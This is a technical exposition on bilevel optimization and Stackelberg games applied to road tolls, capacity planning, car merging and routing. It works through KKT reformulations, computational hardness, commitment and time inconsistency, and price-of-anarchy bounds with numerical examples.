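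The complementarity condition μy = 0 makes the feasible set nonconvex. The midpoint of the two solutions, x = 0.9, y = 0.35 and μ = 0.25, satisfies every other condition but violates this one. Because the set is not convex, a local minimum need not be the global one.

Enumeration can help here by providing a starting point for a local method. Among tolls of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, a toll of 0.5 gives the authority its lowest cost, −0.1. A local method started there reaches a toll of 0.3.

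### When the optimality conditions give the wrong answer

Replacing the follower's problem with its KKT conditions is valid if, for every x the leader might choose, the problem is convex in y and its constraints satisfy a regularity condition called a constraint qualification.

Driving problems are often not convex. The follower can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the best path on each side satisfies the KKT conditions even if one is much worse for the follower. A solver that optimizes the leader's objective may then return a solution in which the follower takes the worse path, because that path is better for the leader.

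Without a constraint qualification, the true solution may have no multipliers. For example, a follower who minimizes y subject to y² ≤ 0 can only choose y = 0, but the first KKT condition is then 1 + 2μ·0 = 0, which no μ satisfies. The solver would therefore discard the right answer. *Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations of nonlinear pessimistic bilevel programming* (Parra and Salas, 2026) shows that this can happen when the leader plans for the follower to break ties unfavorably. In Zeng's reformulation, the leader names a benchmark reply, and an opponent then picks the worst reply for the leader among those at least as good for the follower. If the benchmark is a best response, the set of allowed replies can be so thin that no multipliers exist. Admitting replies that are worse for the follower by up to ε restores the multipliers. As ε shrinks, the solutions approach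 the pessimistic one, provided that it exists and that the solver gets close to the global minimum each time.

Even with a convex follower and a constraint qualification, the KKT version can have local minima that the original problem lacks. *Sufficient optimality conditions in bilevel programming* (2019) avoids the KKT version partly for this reason. Suppose the follower minimizes y subject to y ≥ x and y ≥ −x, so that its reply is |x|, and the leader minimizes (x − 1)². The leader's best choice is x = 1. At x = 0, however, both constraints bind, and any two nonnegative multipliers that sum to 1 satisfy the KKT conditions. If both multipliers are 1/2, they stay positive under small changes, so both constraints must still bind, which is possible only at x = 0. This point is therefore a local minimum of the KKT version with a cost of 1, although the leader could lower its cost by moving x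 toward 1.

*A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) describes an alternative reformulation that has the same local and global solutions as the original problem. It requires the follower's cost to be no higher than the lowest cost the follower can achieve at x. That lowest cost is generally not a smooth function of x, which makes the reformulation hard for standard solvers to handle.

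### Switches and duality

Mixed-integer methods turn complementarity into a switch z that is either 0 or 1. In the toll example, with x between 0 and 2, the condition μy = 0 becomes

$$y \le Mz, \qquad \mu \le M(1-z),$$

where M is a number at least as large as y and μ can ever be. Here M = 1 is enough. The solver first lets z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex, and finds a cost of −0.48 at x = 0.9. No solution can do better than this. It then fixes z at 1 and finds −0.12, fixes z at 0 and finds 0, and so knows that −0.12 is the global minimum. If M is too small the answer is wrong: M = 0.5 rules out traffic above 0.5, and the solver returns x = 0.5 without any warning. If M is too large the bound is useless, at −5.88 for M = 10. Each further complementarity condition adds a switch and doubles the number of cases. Solvers can rule out many of them early, but not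 always enough.

Ouattara and Aswani (2016), in *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level*, replace all the complementarity conditions with a single inequality. For every μ ≥ 0, a dual function h(μ, x) gives a lower bound on what the follower must pay. A reply that costs no more than this bound must be a best response. In the toll example h is −(1 − x + μ)²/2, and the inequality f ≤ h becomes

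$$\tfrac12\,(y-(1-x)-\mu)^2+\mu y \ \le\ 0.$$

Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero, which gives the KKT conditions again. The single inequality is useful because a solver can loosen it by replacing the 0 on the right with a small ε. Ouattara and Aswani prove that a constraint qualification then holds. Their algorithm solves the follower's problem at the current x to get a starting point, runs a standard nonlinear solver on the loosened problem, shrinks ε, and repeats. The global minima of the loosened problems converge to those of the original, but a standard solver may find only a local minimum.

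The starting value of ε can affect which minimum a local method finds. In the toll example with ε = 0.5, the empty-road minimum disappears, so a local method reaches x = 0.3 from any starting point and stays there as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01, a false minimum remains near x = 1.44.

### Why no method is both fast and exact

Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard to solve even when every formula in them is linear. Vicente and colleagues showed in 1994 that, for these linear problems, even checking whether a given solution is a local minimum is NP-hard. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites both results.

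A small example shows why linear bilevel problems can be hard to solve. Let the follower maximize y subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. Its reply is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. If the leader's objective heavily penalizes y, the leader therefore has to choose 0 or 1 for x, which makes x a yes-or-no decision. With many such followers, a linear bilevel problem can represent any problem with yes-or-no decisions and linear constraints, and many of those are known to be hard. Many road problems, including choosing the best routes for a fleet, are also NP-hard.

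On a road network, a Wardrop equilibrium adds one complementarity condition per route, requiring the route to be either empty or among the quickest. The Sioux Falls test network has 528 origin-destination pairs, so even two candidate routes per pair would give 1,056 of these either-or conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that exact solution is feasible only for small networks and problems with special structure.

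### Differentiating through the drivers' response

Large networks therefore call for local methods, which use the rate at which the leader's cost changes with a toll or a road's capacity. The older way to compute this rate is to differentiate the equilibrium conditions, which requires solving a large system of equations. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of origin–destination pairs.

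Li and colleagues instead simulate how drivers reach the equilibrium. For each simulated day, the program multiplies the share of drivers on each route by $e^{-rc}$, where c is the route's cost and r sets the speed of adjustment, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If two routes have equal shares and cost 20 and 10 minutes, and r is 0.1, the slower route's share falls from 50% to 27% in a day. They prove that the process converges to a Wardrop equilibrium under mild conditions, if r is small enough and the starting routes include those the equilibrium uses. The program then applies the chain rule backward through every simulated day to get the slope of the leader's cost, changes the leader's decision a little, and starts again. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of routes.

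In a faster version, the leader looks a fixed number of days ahead, and the leader and followers adjust at the same time, without waiting for equilibrium. Li and colleagues have no proof that this version converges.

They tested both on the problem of adding road capacity, in which the leader minimizes travel time plus building costs. The cost if the leader could also choose every driver's route is a lower bound for any solution. The table shows how far above that bound each result was, and the computing time. Simulated annealing is a general-purpose search that makes partly random changes.

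| Network (origin–destination pairs) | No new capacity | Differentiating to equilibrium | Looking 10 days ahead | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls (528) | 28.63% | 2.83%, 19 s | 3.23%, 1.3 s | 2.83%, 24 min |
| Barcelona (7,865) | 4.33% | 2.62%, 7.3 min | 2.67%, 1.4 min | 3.00%, 8.6 h |
| Chicago Sketch (93,512) | 6.92% | 3.39%, 81 min | 3.40%, 4.4 min | 3.48%, 37 h |

The Chicago result is therefore at most 3.39% worse than the optimum, which is unknown. The older differentiation method matched the new one on Sioux Falls in 117 seconds, but it failed to converge on Barcelona and ran out of memory on Chicago Sketch.

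Some planners use a simpler method, in which the leader and the drivers take turns responding to each other until neither wants to change. This finds a Nash equilibrium, because the leader never anticipates the drivers' reaction. On the small Braess network, where widening one link makes everyone's trip longer, the simpler method spent heavily on that link, while the new methods spent nothing on it. The simpler method's total cost was 34% above the optimum. On Chicago Sketch, it came within 3.43% of the benchmark in 90 seconds, so the gain from anticipating drivers' reactions depends heavily on the network.

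Tolls are harder to optimize, and local minima affect the result. Li and colleagues measured the share of avoidable delay that remained, where 100% is the result without tolls and 0% is the system optimum. On the small Hearn network, with three links open to tolls, the best tolls leave 73.1%. Every gradient method that started from zero tolls stopped at 97.6%, but the same methods reached 73.1% or very nearly when they started from tolls suggested by simpler rules of thumb. On Sioux Falls, a better start improved the result from 21.3% to 16.5%. An earlier method could only bound the optimum there between 5.6% and 23.9%. On Chicago Sketch, the best tolls found for 40 links left 91.8%, and simulated annealing did worse than no tolls after running for more than a day.

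### Comparing equilibria without derivatives

The leader's cost can have a kink wherever drivers start or stop using a route, as it does at x = 1 in the toll example, and it has no slope there. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* uses a method that needs only the leader's cost at equilibrium. The method changes all the leader's settings by a distance ρ in a random direction and finds the new equilibrium, then does the same in the opposite direction. It then updates the settings toward the side with the lower cost. Each update averages the results from several random directions.

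In the toll example, if the method starts at x = 1.5 with ρ = 0.1, it compares tolls of 1.4 and 1.6, finds a cost of 0.005 at both, and stays put. With ρ = 1 it compares 0.5 and 2.5, whose costs are −0.1 and 0.5, and moves down. It settles near 0.75, and shorter probes from there lead to 0.3. Wide probes can thus get past a bad local minimum, but the theorem guarantees only a point from which, allowing for the slopes within a distance ρ, there is almost no way to improve. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the amount of work by 64.

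The experiments compared the method with an earlier one (not that of Li and colleagues) that differentiates through the equilibrium calculation. On a road network with 82 links and 31 million possible routes, each step was about 23 times as fast, and peak memory fell from 10.2 to 0.28 gigabytes, with similar total travel costs. In a harder test, users chose round trips through a fixed set of stops on a network with 176 links, which allows about 380 trillion trips. The earlier method needed 194 gigabytes and completed no more than five steps in ten hours. The new method took about 37 seconds a step, or about a sixth of that when it sampled 1,000 trips at a time, favoring short ones.

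These networks are far smaller than Chicago Sketch, so the speeds do not show which approach would be faster on a whole city. Since the method uses only the leader's cost at equilibrium, an authority could in principle measure that cost on real roads instead of computing it. In the experiments, however, a program computed every equilibrium from known cost functions. On real roads, each comparison would require changing the tolls twice and waiting each time for drivers to settle, while weather and demand also affected the traffic.

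## Games played over time

Drivers and road authorities usually choose more than once. A driver adjusts speed many times during a merge, and an authority can change a toll every month. The leader in such a game can commit to all its actions at the start or lead one step at a time. Committing at the start usually gives the leader a better outcome, but the leader will often want to drop the plan once the follower has acted on it.

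### State, costs and information

A dynamic game has a state, which sums up everything about the past that matters for the future, such as the positions and speeds of the cars. Control engineers write x for the state, and u and v for the choices of the leader and the follower. Over T steps, the state and each player's total cost are

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,v_t),\qquad J_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_i(x_t,u_t,v_t)+m_i(x_T),$$

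where $\ell_i$ is player i's cost in one step and $m_i$ is its cost for the final state. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, makes each player's information part of the definition of the game, because the same costs can lead to different outcomes when the players know different things.

Stackelberg games of this kind entered control theory in the early 1970s. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, studied leaders who fix a schedule in advance. Their second paper that year, *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, let the players' choices depend on the state. Three solutions came out of this work:

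- In an open-loop solution, the leader announces a schedule $u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}$ at the start, and the follower replies with a schedule of its own. Neither schedule depends on what happens later.
- In a closed-loop solution, the leader announces a rule at the start that gives its choice at every step as a function of the state. The follower replies to the whole rule.
- In a feedback solution, the leader commits only to its current choice. At each step it sees the state and chooses, and the follower sees both and replies.

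Many authors call the open-loop and closed-loop solutions global, because the leader commits for the whole game.

The feedback solution comes from working backward. Let $V_i^t(x)$ be player i's cost from step t onward if the state is x, with $V_i^T(x)=m_i(x)$. At each step, the follower's reply and the leader's choice are

$$v_t(x,u)\in\arg\min_v\ \ell_F(x,u,v)+V_F^{t+1}(f(x,u,v)),$$

$$u_t(x)\in\arg\min_u\ \ell_L(x,u,v_t(x,u))+V_L^{t+1}(f(x,u,v_t(x,u))).$$

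Substituting these choices into the leader's and follower's costs gives $V_L^t$ and $V_F^t$, and the calculation then moves one step earlier. Each step is a one-shot Stackelberg game whose costs include those of later steps.

### A toll that changes after the sale

Suppose a road is worth 5 to each driver, and a driver needs a transponder costing 2 to use it. An authority that can commit announces a toll of 3. Drivers then pay 5 in total for something worth 5, so they are willing to buy, and the authority collects 3 from each. (A toll of 2.99 would give them a definite reason to buy.)

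An authority that cannot commit sets the toll after drivers have bought. Drivers cannot recover the 2 they spent, so they will pay up to 5 to use the road, and the authority charges 5. Drivers who foresee this expect to lose 2, so nobody buys and revenue is 0. The outcome with commitment is the open-loop solution, and the outcome without it is the feedback solution.

Partial trust gives an outcome in between. If drivers think the authority will keep its promise with probability q and otherwise charge 5, they buy when the promised toll is at most 5 − 2/q. With q = 0.8, the highest promised toll at which they buy is 2.50. With q below 0.4, they would not buy even if the authority promised free use.

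The toll of 3 is time-inconsistent. Lü, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, define the property by solving the game at the start, playing it until some later time, and solving it again from the state it has reached. The original solution is time-inconsistent if its remainder differs from the new solution. *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games* (2012) traces the problem to the follower, whose choice at every moment depends on the leader's entire plan. The leader's promise about later steps therefore affects what the follower does early on. Once the follower has acted, keeping the promise only makes the leader worse off. The follower has no matching incentive to deviate because, as Cruz points out, its original plan remains optimal as long as the leader keeps to its strategy.

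The equations for an open-loop leader include a variable that tracks the leader's commitments to the follower. It starts at 0, when the leader has no commitments, and moves away from 0 as the follower acts on the leader's plan. Solving the game again midway resets it to 0. Lü and colleagues use this reset to prove that the leader's plan is time-inconsistent in a simple class of games. If solving the game again at any time always gave the same plan, the variable would have to stay at 0 throughout, which is possible only if the leader never acts and the state is 0 from the beginning.

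A feedback solution is time-consistent by construction. The standard textbook, Başar and Olsder's *Dynamic noncooperative game theory* (1982), distinguishes strong consistency, where a solution remains an equilibrium after any history, including mistakes, from weak consistency, where it does so only if everyone has followed it so far. Ni, Liu and Zhang's *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022) constructs a weakly consistent open-loop plan by treating the leader at each moment as a separate player who takes the later ones into account. The strong form is more useful on a road, since other drivers rarely behave exactly as predicted.

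### Two cars that are too close

Linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs, are the main class that can be solved with formulas. Suppose two cars in one lane are 10 meters closer than they should be. In each step the front car, which is the leader, can pull ahead by u meters and the rear car can drop back by v, so a shortfall of x becomes x − u − v. Each car's cost in a step is the square of its own adjustment plus the square of the remaining shortfall.

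Let $W_L$ and $W_F$ be the weights that the leader and follower put on the remaining squared shortfall, with all later costs included. The follower minimizes $v^2+W_F(x-u-v)^2$, which gives

$$v=\frac{W_F}{1+W_F}(x-u),\qquad x-u-v=s(x-u),\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+W_F}.$$

The leader anticipates this and minimizes $u^2+W_L s^2(x-u)^2$, so

$$u=\frac{W_L s^2}{1+W_L s^2}\,x.$$

Both choices are proportional to the shortfall. Substituting them back shows that the costs from this step onward are $P_L x^2$ and $P_F x^2$, where

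$$P_L=\frac{W_L s^2}{1+W_L s^2},\qquad P_F=\frac{s\,W_F}{(1+W_L s^2)^2}.$$

In the last step both weights are 1, so the leader closes a fifth of the shortfall and the follower closes half of what is left. This gives $P_L=0.2$ and $P_F=0.32$. One step earlier the weights are $W_L=1+P_L=1.2$ and $W_F=1+P_F=1.32$, and the same formulas apply, so the leader closes about 18% of the shortfall. Recursions of this type are called coupled Riccati equations. With several state variables the weights become matrices and the divisions become matrix inversions, but one backward pass still solves the game.

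In continuous time the recursion becomes a pair of differential equations. Economists and engineers long derived them by letting the time steps shrink, without proving that this was valid. Lü and colleagues derived the same equations another way for linear-quadratic games with random disturbances. They also proved that a solution exists over any length of time in several cases, including games with a single state variable and one-dimensional choices. Earlier results required a short horizon and disturbances that the players could not influence.

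The two cars also show what a commitment is worth. If the leader fixes a schedule $u_0,u_1$ for two steps, the follower's best reply leaves shortfalls of $(20-2u_0+u_1)/5$ and $(10-u_0-2u_1)/5$, and the leader's total cost simplifies to

$$u_0^2+u_1^2+\frac{(10-u_0)^2+u_1^2}{5}.$$

This is lowest at $u_0=1.67$ and $u_1=0$. The front car commits to doing nothing in the second step, so the rear car does more in the first. But at the second step, 3.33 meters are still missing, and the front car would do better to close a fifth of that. The table compares this plan with the alternatives.

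| | Front car closes (step 1, step 2) | Rear car closes (step 1, step 2) | Front car's cost | Rear car's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose simultaneously at each step | 3.55, 0.97 | 3.55, 0.97 | 22.89 | 22.89 |
| Front car leads one step at a time | 1.82, 0.70 | 4.65, 1.41 | 18.23 | 38.04 |
| Front car announces a schedule and keeps it | 1.67, 0 | 5.00, 1.67 | 16.67 | 41.67 |
| Front car announces a schedule and drops it | 1.67, 0.67 | 5.00, 1.33 | 16.11 | 39.67 |

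The front car does best by breaking its promise if the rear car believed it. If the rear car expects the front car to break the promise, it closes only 4.65 meters in the first step, and the front car's cost rises to 18.23.

A closed-loop rule can do better still, because it can include a threat. Suppose the front car announces that after the first step it will fall back 10 meters for every meter still missing. The rear car then closes about 9.5 meters at once, and the front car's cost drops to 3.25. A harsher threat lowers the cost further, so there is no best one. Lü and colleagues meet the same difficulty in general linear-quadratic games, so they limit how strongly the leader's rule can respond to the state, and the best rule responds as strongly as the limit allows. This is one reason closed-loop solutions are hard to compute. The threat is also empty, since carrying it out would hurt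 the front car too.

A leader who leads step by step has no such guarantee of gaining. Simaan and Cruz gave an example in which the feedback leader does no better than in the simultaneous game. Başar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), in *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution*, found that the result can depend on who leads. In their model, workers bargain over their share of output and capitalists decide how much of the rest to invest. The outcome is the same as in the simultaneous game if the workers lead, but both groups are better off if the capitalists lead, because the workers ask for less when the investment is announced in advance.

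### Solvers for constrained games

Cars have to stay on the road and apart from each other, and the simple formulas no longer apply under these inequality constraints. Even in a linear-quadratic game, the control rules change slope wherever a constraint starts to bind, and a feedback solution may not exist. If the follower's best reply jumps at some point, the leader's cost can jump there too and may have no minimum, as in the signal game with unfavorable ties.

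Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024), in *The Computation of Approximate Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria*, write the game as nested optimization problems, one for each player at each step. They replace each problem with its KKT conditions, working backward from the last player at the last step to the first player at the first step. Each player's conditions include the derivative of the next player's rule, so a solver that uses derivatives needs the second derivative of that rule, and the order keeps growing with more players and steps. Li and colleagues avoid this by treating every rule as linear near the current solution, which leaves only first derivatives. They also relax the complementarity conditions by setting the product of each inequality constraint's value and its multiplier to a small positive number ρ, which they gradually shrink to 0. For a nonlinear game, the solver repeats this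 on a linear-quadratic approximation around its latest solution.

They prove that the errors in the approximate conditions shrink exponentially fast if those conditions are well behaved, and that the limit is a local equilibrium if it also passes a second-order test. They cannot bound how far the straight-line approximation may shift the solution, and acknowledge that it could lead to a different equilibrium. In a 20-step test with two cars whose lanes merge, the errors fell steadily from ten random starting positions. In one run, the initial guess put a car off the road, but both paths satisfied the constraints by the sixth iteration. Because each car's cost function was known, the test shows that the solver works but not whether drivers behave this way.

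Ghosh and Reddy (2026) give an exact method for open-loop games in *Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints*. The constraints can involve both players at once, such as a limit on the road capacity they share. Under their assumptions, the follower has a single best reply to any schedule the leader announces, and a Riccati equation turns the follower's KKT conditions into linear equations plus either-or conditions. The leader's problem then has a quadratic cost, and only the either-or conditions make it nonconvex. A mixed-integer solver can handle these with the 0-or-1 switches described for tolls and find the global optimum.

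In one example, two senders in a communication network share two battery-powered relays for 30 steps. Traffic drains the batteries, so if both start with a charge of 10, the relays can carry only 180 units in total, although the destinations could accept 240. If the senders choose simultaneously, each gets half of the traffic through. If one announces its schedule first, it gets about 0.64 of the total, because the other has to plan around the charge the leader has already claimed. Solving this took one second on a desktop computer.

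The leader's advantage depends on how scarce battery charge is. When one relay starts with a charge of only 3, the leader sends about 74.5% of all traffic and is the only one to use that relay. When it starts with 16 or more, the batteries have enough charge to send everything the destinations accept, and the leader and follower get equal shares. The leader still gains from choosing when and through which relay to send. At the highest starting charge in the range, its cost is about 39 lower than under simultaneous choice, and the follower's is about 118 higher. These figures assume that the leader commits to a plan for all 30 steps. Ghosh and Reddy leave the feedback version to future work.

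Neither method is designed for a whole city's drivers. When there are very many followers, *Multiscale Control of Stackelberg Games* (Herty, Steffensen and Thünen, 2020) replaces them with a continuous density, much as a Wardrop equilibrium does.

### Replanning undoes commitment

A car under receding-horizon control repeatedly re-solves the game. Cruz noted in 1975 that a leader that can recompute its strategy at set times may never carry out any part of a plan beyond the first interval, and that its behavior may fluctuate.

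The rest of each plan is then only a forecast, which can be wrong. In the two-car game, a planner that solves for an open-loop schedule at every step will predict in the first step that it will do nothing in the second, then close 0.67 meters when the second step arrives. The rear car's predicted response is therefore based on a schedule that the planner will not follow. Li and colleagues give an example in which the two methods lead to different behavior even though nothing unexpected happens. Under the feedback solution, the leader moves toward the goal and the follower comes after it. A leader that keeps re-solving the open-loop game stays where it is and waits for the follower to approach.

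A planner can avoid the wrong forecasts by computing the feedback solution, which already accounts for every later change of plan. But it then loses the benefit of committing for longer, and very fast replanning can remove the leader's remaining advantage. In the last step of the two-car game, the rear car makes up half of every meter the front car leaves undone, so the front car gains by holding back. If the cost function depends on the speed of adjustment and each step is a hundredth as long, the rear car makes up only about 1% within the step. The front car then gains almost nothing by moving first, and the outcome approaches the simultaneous one. Similarly, in the continuous-time equations of Lü and colleagues, the follower's reply at any instant depends on the state and not on the leader's action at that instant, unless the follower's choice affects the random disturbances.

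Giving up replanning would be worse for a car. Suppose the rear car responds slowly, so that 6 meters are missing after the first step instead of 3.33. A front car that follows its schedule and does nothing has a further cost of 9, while one that replans and closes a fifth of the missing distance has a cost of 7.2. With a pedestrian or a sudden stop ahead, failing to replan could cause a crash. A replanning car can commit to little beyond what it has already done, such as the meters it has moved.

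### Repetition and published rules

Repeated interaction, which Ling and colleagues use to justify commitment, can also keep the toll at 3. Suppose the transponder lasts a year, and drivers stop buying for good if the authority ever breaks its promise. An authority that keeps the toll at 3 collects 3 every year, while one that raises it to 5 collects 5 once and nothing afterward. If money next year is worth δ times as much as money now, keeping the promise pays when

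$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5,$$

or when δ is at least 0.4. An authority that expects to operate the road for decades should easily meet this condition. If the transponder lasted forever, however, drivers who had already bought one would have no later purchase to withhold, and the authority would have to care about new customers.

Başar and colleagues note that strategies with memory let a leader make threats and offer incentives, which their feedback solution rules out. These strategies also make many different equilibria possible, so repetition allows commitment but does not guarantee it. In the transponder game, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to buy in any year, because an authority that nobody trusts has no reason to keep the toll low.

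Two strangers who merge once have no such history, but cars running one company's software encounter other drivers millions of times. If the cars are recognizable, drivers can learn how they behave, and will soon challenge them often if they always give way. The company could also publish the rule its cars follow and let a regulator check that they follow it. The cars could still replan their paths, because the company would be committing only to the rule.

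Publishing the rule helps only if it commits the car to later actions. If the rule tells the car to minimize its own cost again every tenth of a second, the result is the feedback solution, and other drivers can work out that the car will give way whenever doing so lowers its cost. To get the lower cost of 16.67, the front car's software would have to leave the gap alone in the second step even when closing part of it would be better. Likewise, a merging car would have to hold its course even when giving way would be better. No company could publish a rule that makes a car hold its course into a collision, so the commitment has to end well before that point. Other drivers also have to recognize the car and know its rule, and the company must not be free to change the rule overnight with a software update.

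## Theorems on routing part of the traffic

In Stackelberg routing, an operator chooses routes for a fraction α of the traffic, the compliant share, and the other drivers reach a Wardrop equilibrium given those routes. Theorems about this game bound how far total travel time can still exceed the system optimum.

Korilis, Lazar and Orda proposed the idea in 1997 for communication networks. According to Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, they studied parallel links shared by a finite number of users and found the conditions, including the size of the leader's share, under which the leader can bring about the optimum. Roughgarden later gave the problem its usual form, in which each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and the question is how much a leader with any given α can achieve.

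### Two roads

Suppose one unit of traffic can take either of two roads. The first takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, and the second always takes one hour. Selfish drivers all choose the first road, because it never takes longer than the second, and the total travel time is 1. The total, x² + (1 − x), is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.75. The selfish total is 4/3 of this minimum, which is the worst possible ratio on any network where travel times are linear (a constant plus a multiple of the traffic).

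A leader that controls a quarter of the traffic (α = 1/4) does best to send all its cars down the slow road. The other three quarters use the fast road, where the trip takes 0.75 hours, so the total travel time is 0.75² + 0.25 = 0.8125.

The SCALE strategy instead sends α times the optimal flow down every road. Here that puts an eighth of the traffic on each road. The followers all take the fast road, which then carries seven eighths of the traffic, and the total travel time is about 0.891. Half of the leader's cars make no difference, because they take the fast road, as selfish drivers would have done anyway.

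With α = 1/2, the leader fills the slow road to its optimal level, and the average travel time is 0.75 hours, compared with 0.8125 under SCALE. The leader's cars take an hour and everyone else takes half an hour, so the drivers who comply gain nothing from the improvement.

### Largest latency first

Roughgarden's largest-latency-first strategy extends this to any number of parallel roads. (Latency is another word for travel time.)

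1. Compute the system optimum for all the traffic.
2. Rank the roads by their travel time at the optimum, slowest first.
3. Fill the slowest road with its optimal amount of traffic, then the next slowest, and so on until the leader runs out of cars.

Suppose three roads take x, 1/2 + x and 1 hours, where x is the fraction of the traffic on the road. At the optimum they carry 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the traffic and take 0.5, 0.75 and 1 hours, for a total travel time of 0.6875. A leader controlling a fraction α = 3/8 of the traffic sends 1/4 of all traffic to the slowest road, which is that road's optimal load, and the remaining 1/8 to the middle one. The followers all take the first road, and the total is 0.719, compared with 0.75 if everyone chooses selfishly.

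Roughgarden proved that on parallel roads this strategy keeps the total travel time at most 1/α times the optimum, for any travel-time functions. Swamy gives a short proof. Let T be the travel time, at the optimum, on the last road the leader uses. All the leader's cars are on roads that take at least T at the optimum, so the optimal total is at least αT.

The followers' trips cannot take longer than T. If they did, every road would take longer than T, since otherwise some followers would switch. The last road the leader used and all the faster ones would then carry more than their optimal traffic. The slower roads already carry their optimal traffic, so the total would exceed the number of cars. The followers' total travel time is therefore at most (1 − α)T, which is at most (1 − α)/α times the optimum. The leader's cars take no longer on any road than they would at the optimum, so they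 add at most the optimum. The combined travel time is at most 1/α times the optimum.

For linear travel times the bound is 4/(3 + α). A change to the two-road example shows that no strategy can guarantee a ratio below either bound. Let α be 1/4 and narrow the fast road so that it takes 4x/3 hours. The followers alone are enough to fill it until it takes an hour, so the total is 1 whatever the leader does. The optimum is 0.8125, and the ratio is 1.23, or 4/(3 + α). If the fast road instead takes (4x/3)ᵈ hours with a large d, the optimum can put almost three quarters of the traffic on it with almost no travel time. As d grows, the optimal total falls toward 1/4 and the ratio rises toward 4, or 1/α. Without a leader, the ratio on two roads can be arbitrarily large.

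Swamy also shows that if a class of travel-time functions has price of anarchy ρ, largest latency first lowers it to at most α + (1 − α)ρ on parallel roads. This bound concerns only the worst case, and on the narrowed road a leader who controls a quarter of the traffic saves no time.

Largest latency first is not always the best strategy. In the three-road example, a leader with 3/8 of the traffic could send 1/8 of all traffic to the slowest road and 1/4 to the middle one. The followers would still all take the first road, and the total travel time would be 0.703 instead of 0.719. Roughgarden proved that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for parallel roads with linear travel times. For parallel roads, Kumar and Marathe found a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the best strategy as desired.

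### Routes that share roads

On most networks, routes overlap. Swamy extended the guarantee to series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. On these networks, largest latency first gives a total travel time of at most 1 + 1/α times the optimum. The extra 1 appears because the leader's cars may share stretches of road with followers. In a series-parallel network, all the shared stretches of a leader's route lie on a single route that followers use, so the travel time on those stretches adds up to at most T.

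The Braess network is the simplest network that is not series-parallel. Two routes each consist of a road that takes x hours and a road that takes one hour, in opposite orders, and a link that takes no time connects their midpoints. Followers always take both of the x roads, because neither can take more than an hour. An optimal strategy for the leader is to split its cars evenly between the two original routes, which gives a total travel time of 2(1 − α/2)² + α. The total is 2 without a leader and 1.78 with α = 1/4. It reaches the optimum of 1.5 only when the leader controls every car.

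A leader may achieve almost nothing when travel-time functions are steeper and networks are larger. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, proved that for any α below 1 and any number M, there is a network where total travel time is at least M times the optimum whatever the leader does.

Through traffic, a fraction (1 − α)/2 of the total, must cross k bridges in a row. The rest consists of k equal groups of local drivers. Each group can take its own direct road, which always takes an hour, or cross one of the bridges. A bridge takes no time while only the through traffic uses it, but its delay rises to an hour if the whole local group joins. At the optimum, the local drivers all take their direct roads and the through traffic is never delayed. But the bridge is quicker than the direct road as long as anyone in the group stays off it, so all the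 selfish local drivers take the bridge.

The leader cannot stop them, because the local groups make up (1 + α)/2 of the traffic, which is more than the leader's share α. Suppose α is 1/2 and there are 90 bridges. Even if the leader uses all its cars on the local groups, a third of the average group still crosses its bridge and delays the traffic there by a third of an hour. Each through driver loses 30 hours over the 90 bridges. Through traffic makes up a quarter of all traffic, so its delay alone brings the total to 7.5, ten times the optimum of 0.75. With k bridges, the ratio is at least k(1 − α)²/(1 + α)², which grows without limit as k increases. The proof also covers networks with a single origin and destination, where extra roads that jam abruptly above a set flow force the traffic to divide in the same proportions.

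The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the networks that prove it are extreme. If the leader controls 99% of the traffic, a tenfold loss needs about 396,000 bridges in a row, each going from free-flowing to an hour's delay when a tiny group of drivers joins. Bonifaci and colleagues also show that the ratio is bounded on a network of fixed size. With one origin and destination, n junctions and m roads, largest latency first keeps the total within (n − 1)(m + 1/α) times the optimum. For 24 junctions, 76 roads and α = 1/4, this bound is 1,840, which is too large to be of practical use.

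The guarantees are much stronger if travel times do not rise too steeply with traffic. The table gives upper limits on total travel time, as multiples of the optimum. The fourth power matters because a common formula for road travel times multiplies the free-flow time by 1 + 0.15(f/c)⁴, where f is the traffic and c is the road's capacity.

| Network | Travel times | Strategy | Bound | α = 1/4 | α = 1/2 |
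|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | Any | Largest latency first | 1/α | 4 | 2 |
| Parallel roads | Linear | Largest latency first | 4/(3 + α) | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Series-parallel | Any | Largest latency first | 1 + 1/α | 5 | 3 |
| Any | Linear | SCALE | s²/(2s − 1), with s = 1 + √(1 − α) | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| Any | Up to fourth power | SCALE | No simple formula | 1.94 | 1.70 |
| Any | Any | Any | None in terms of α alone | – | – |

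Without a leader, total travel time is at most 1.33 times the minimum possible when travel times are linear, and at most 2.15 times when they grow with the fourth power of traffic. With two roads, SCALE wastes some of the leader's cars, but on any network with linear travel times, its total travel time is less than 1.12 times that of the leader's best strategy.

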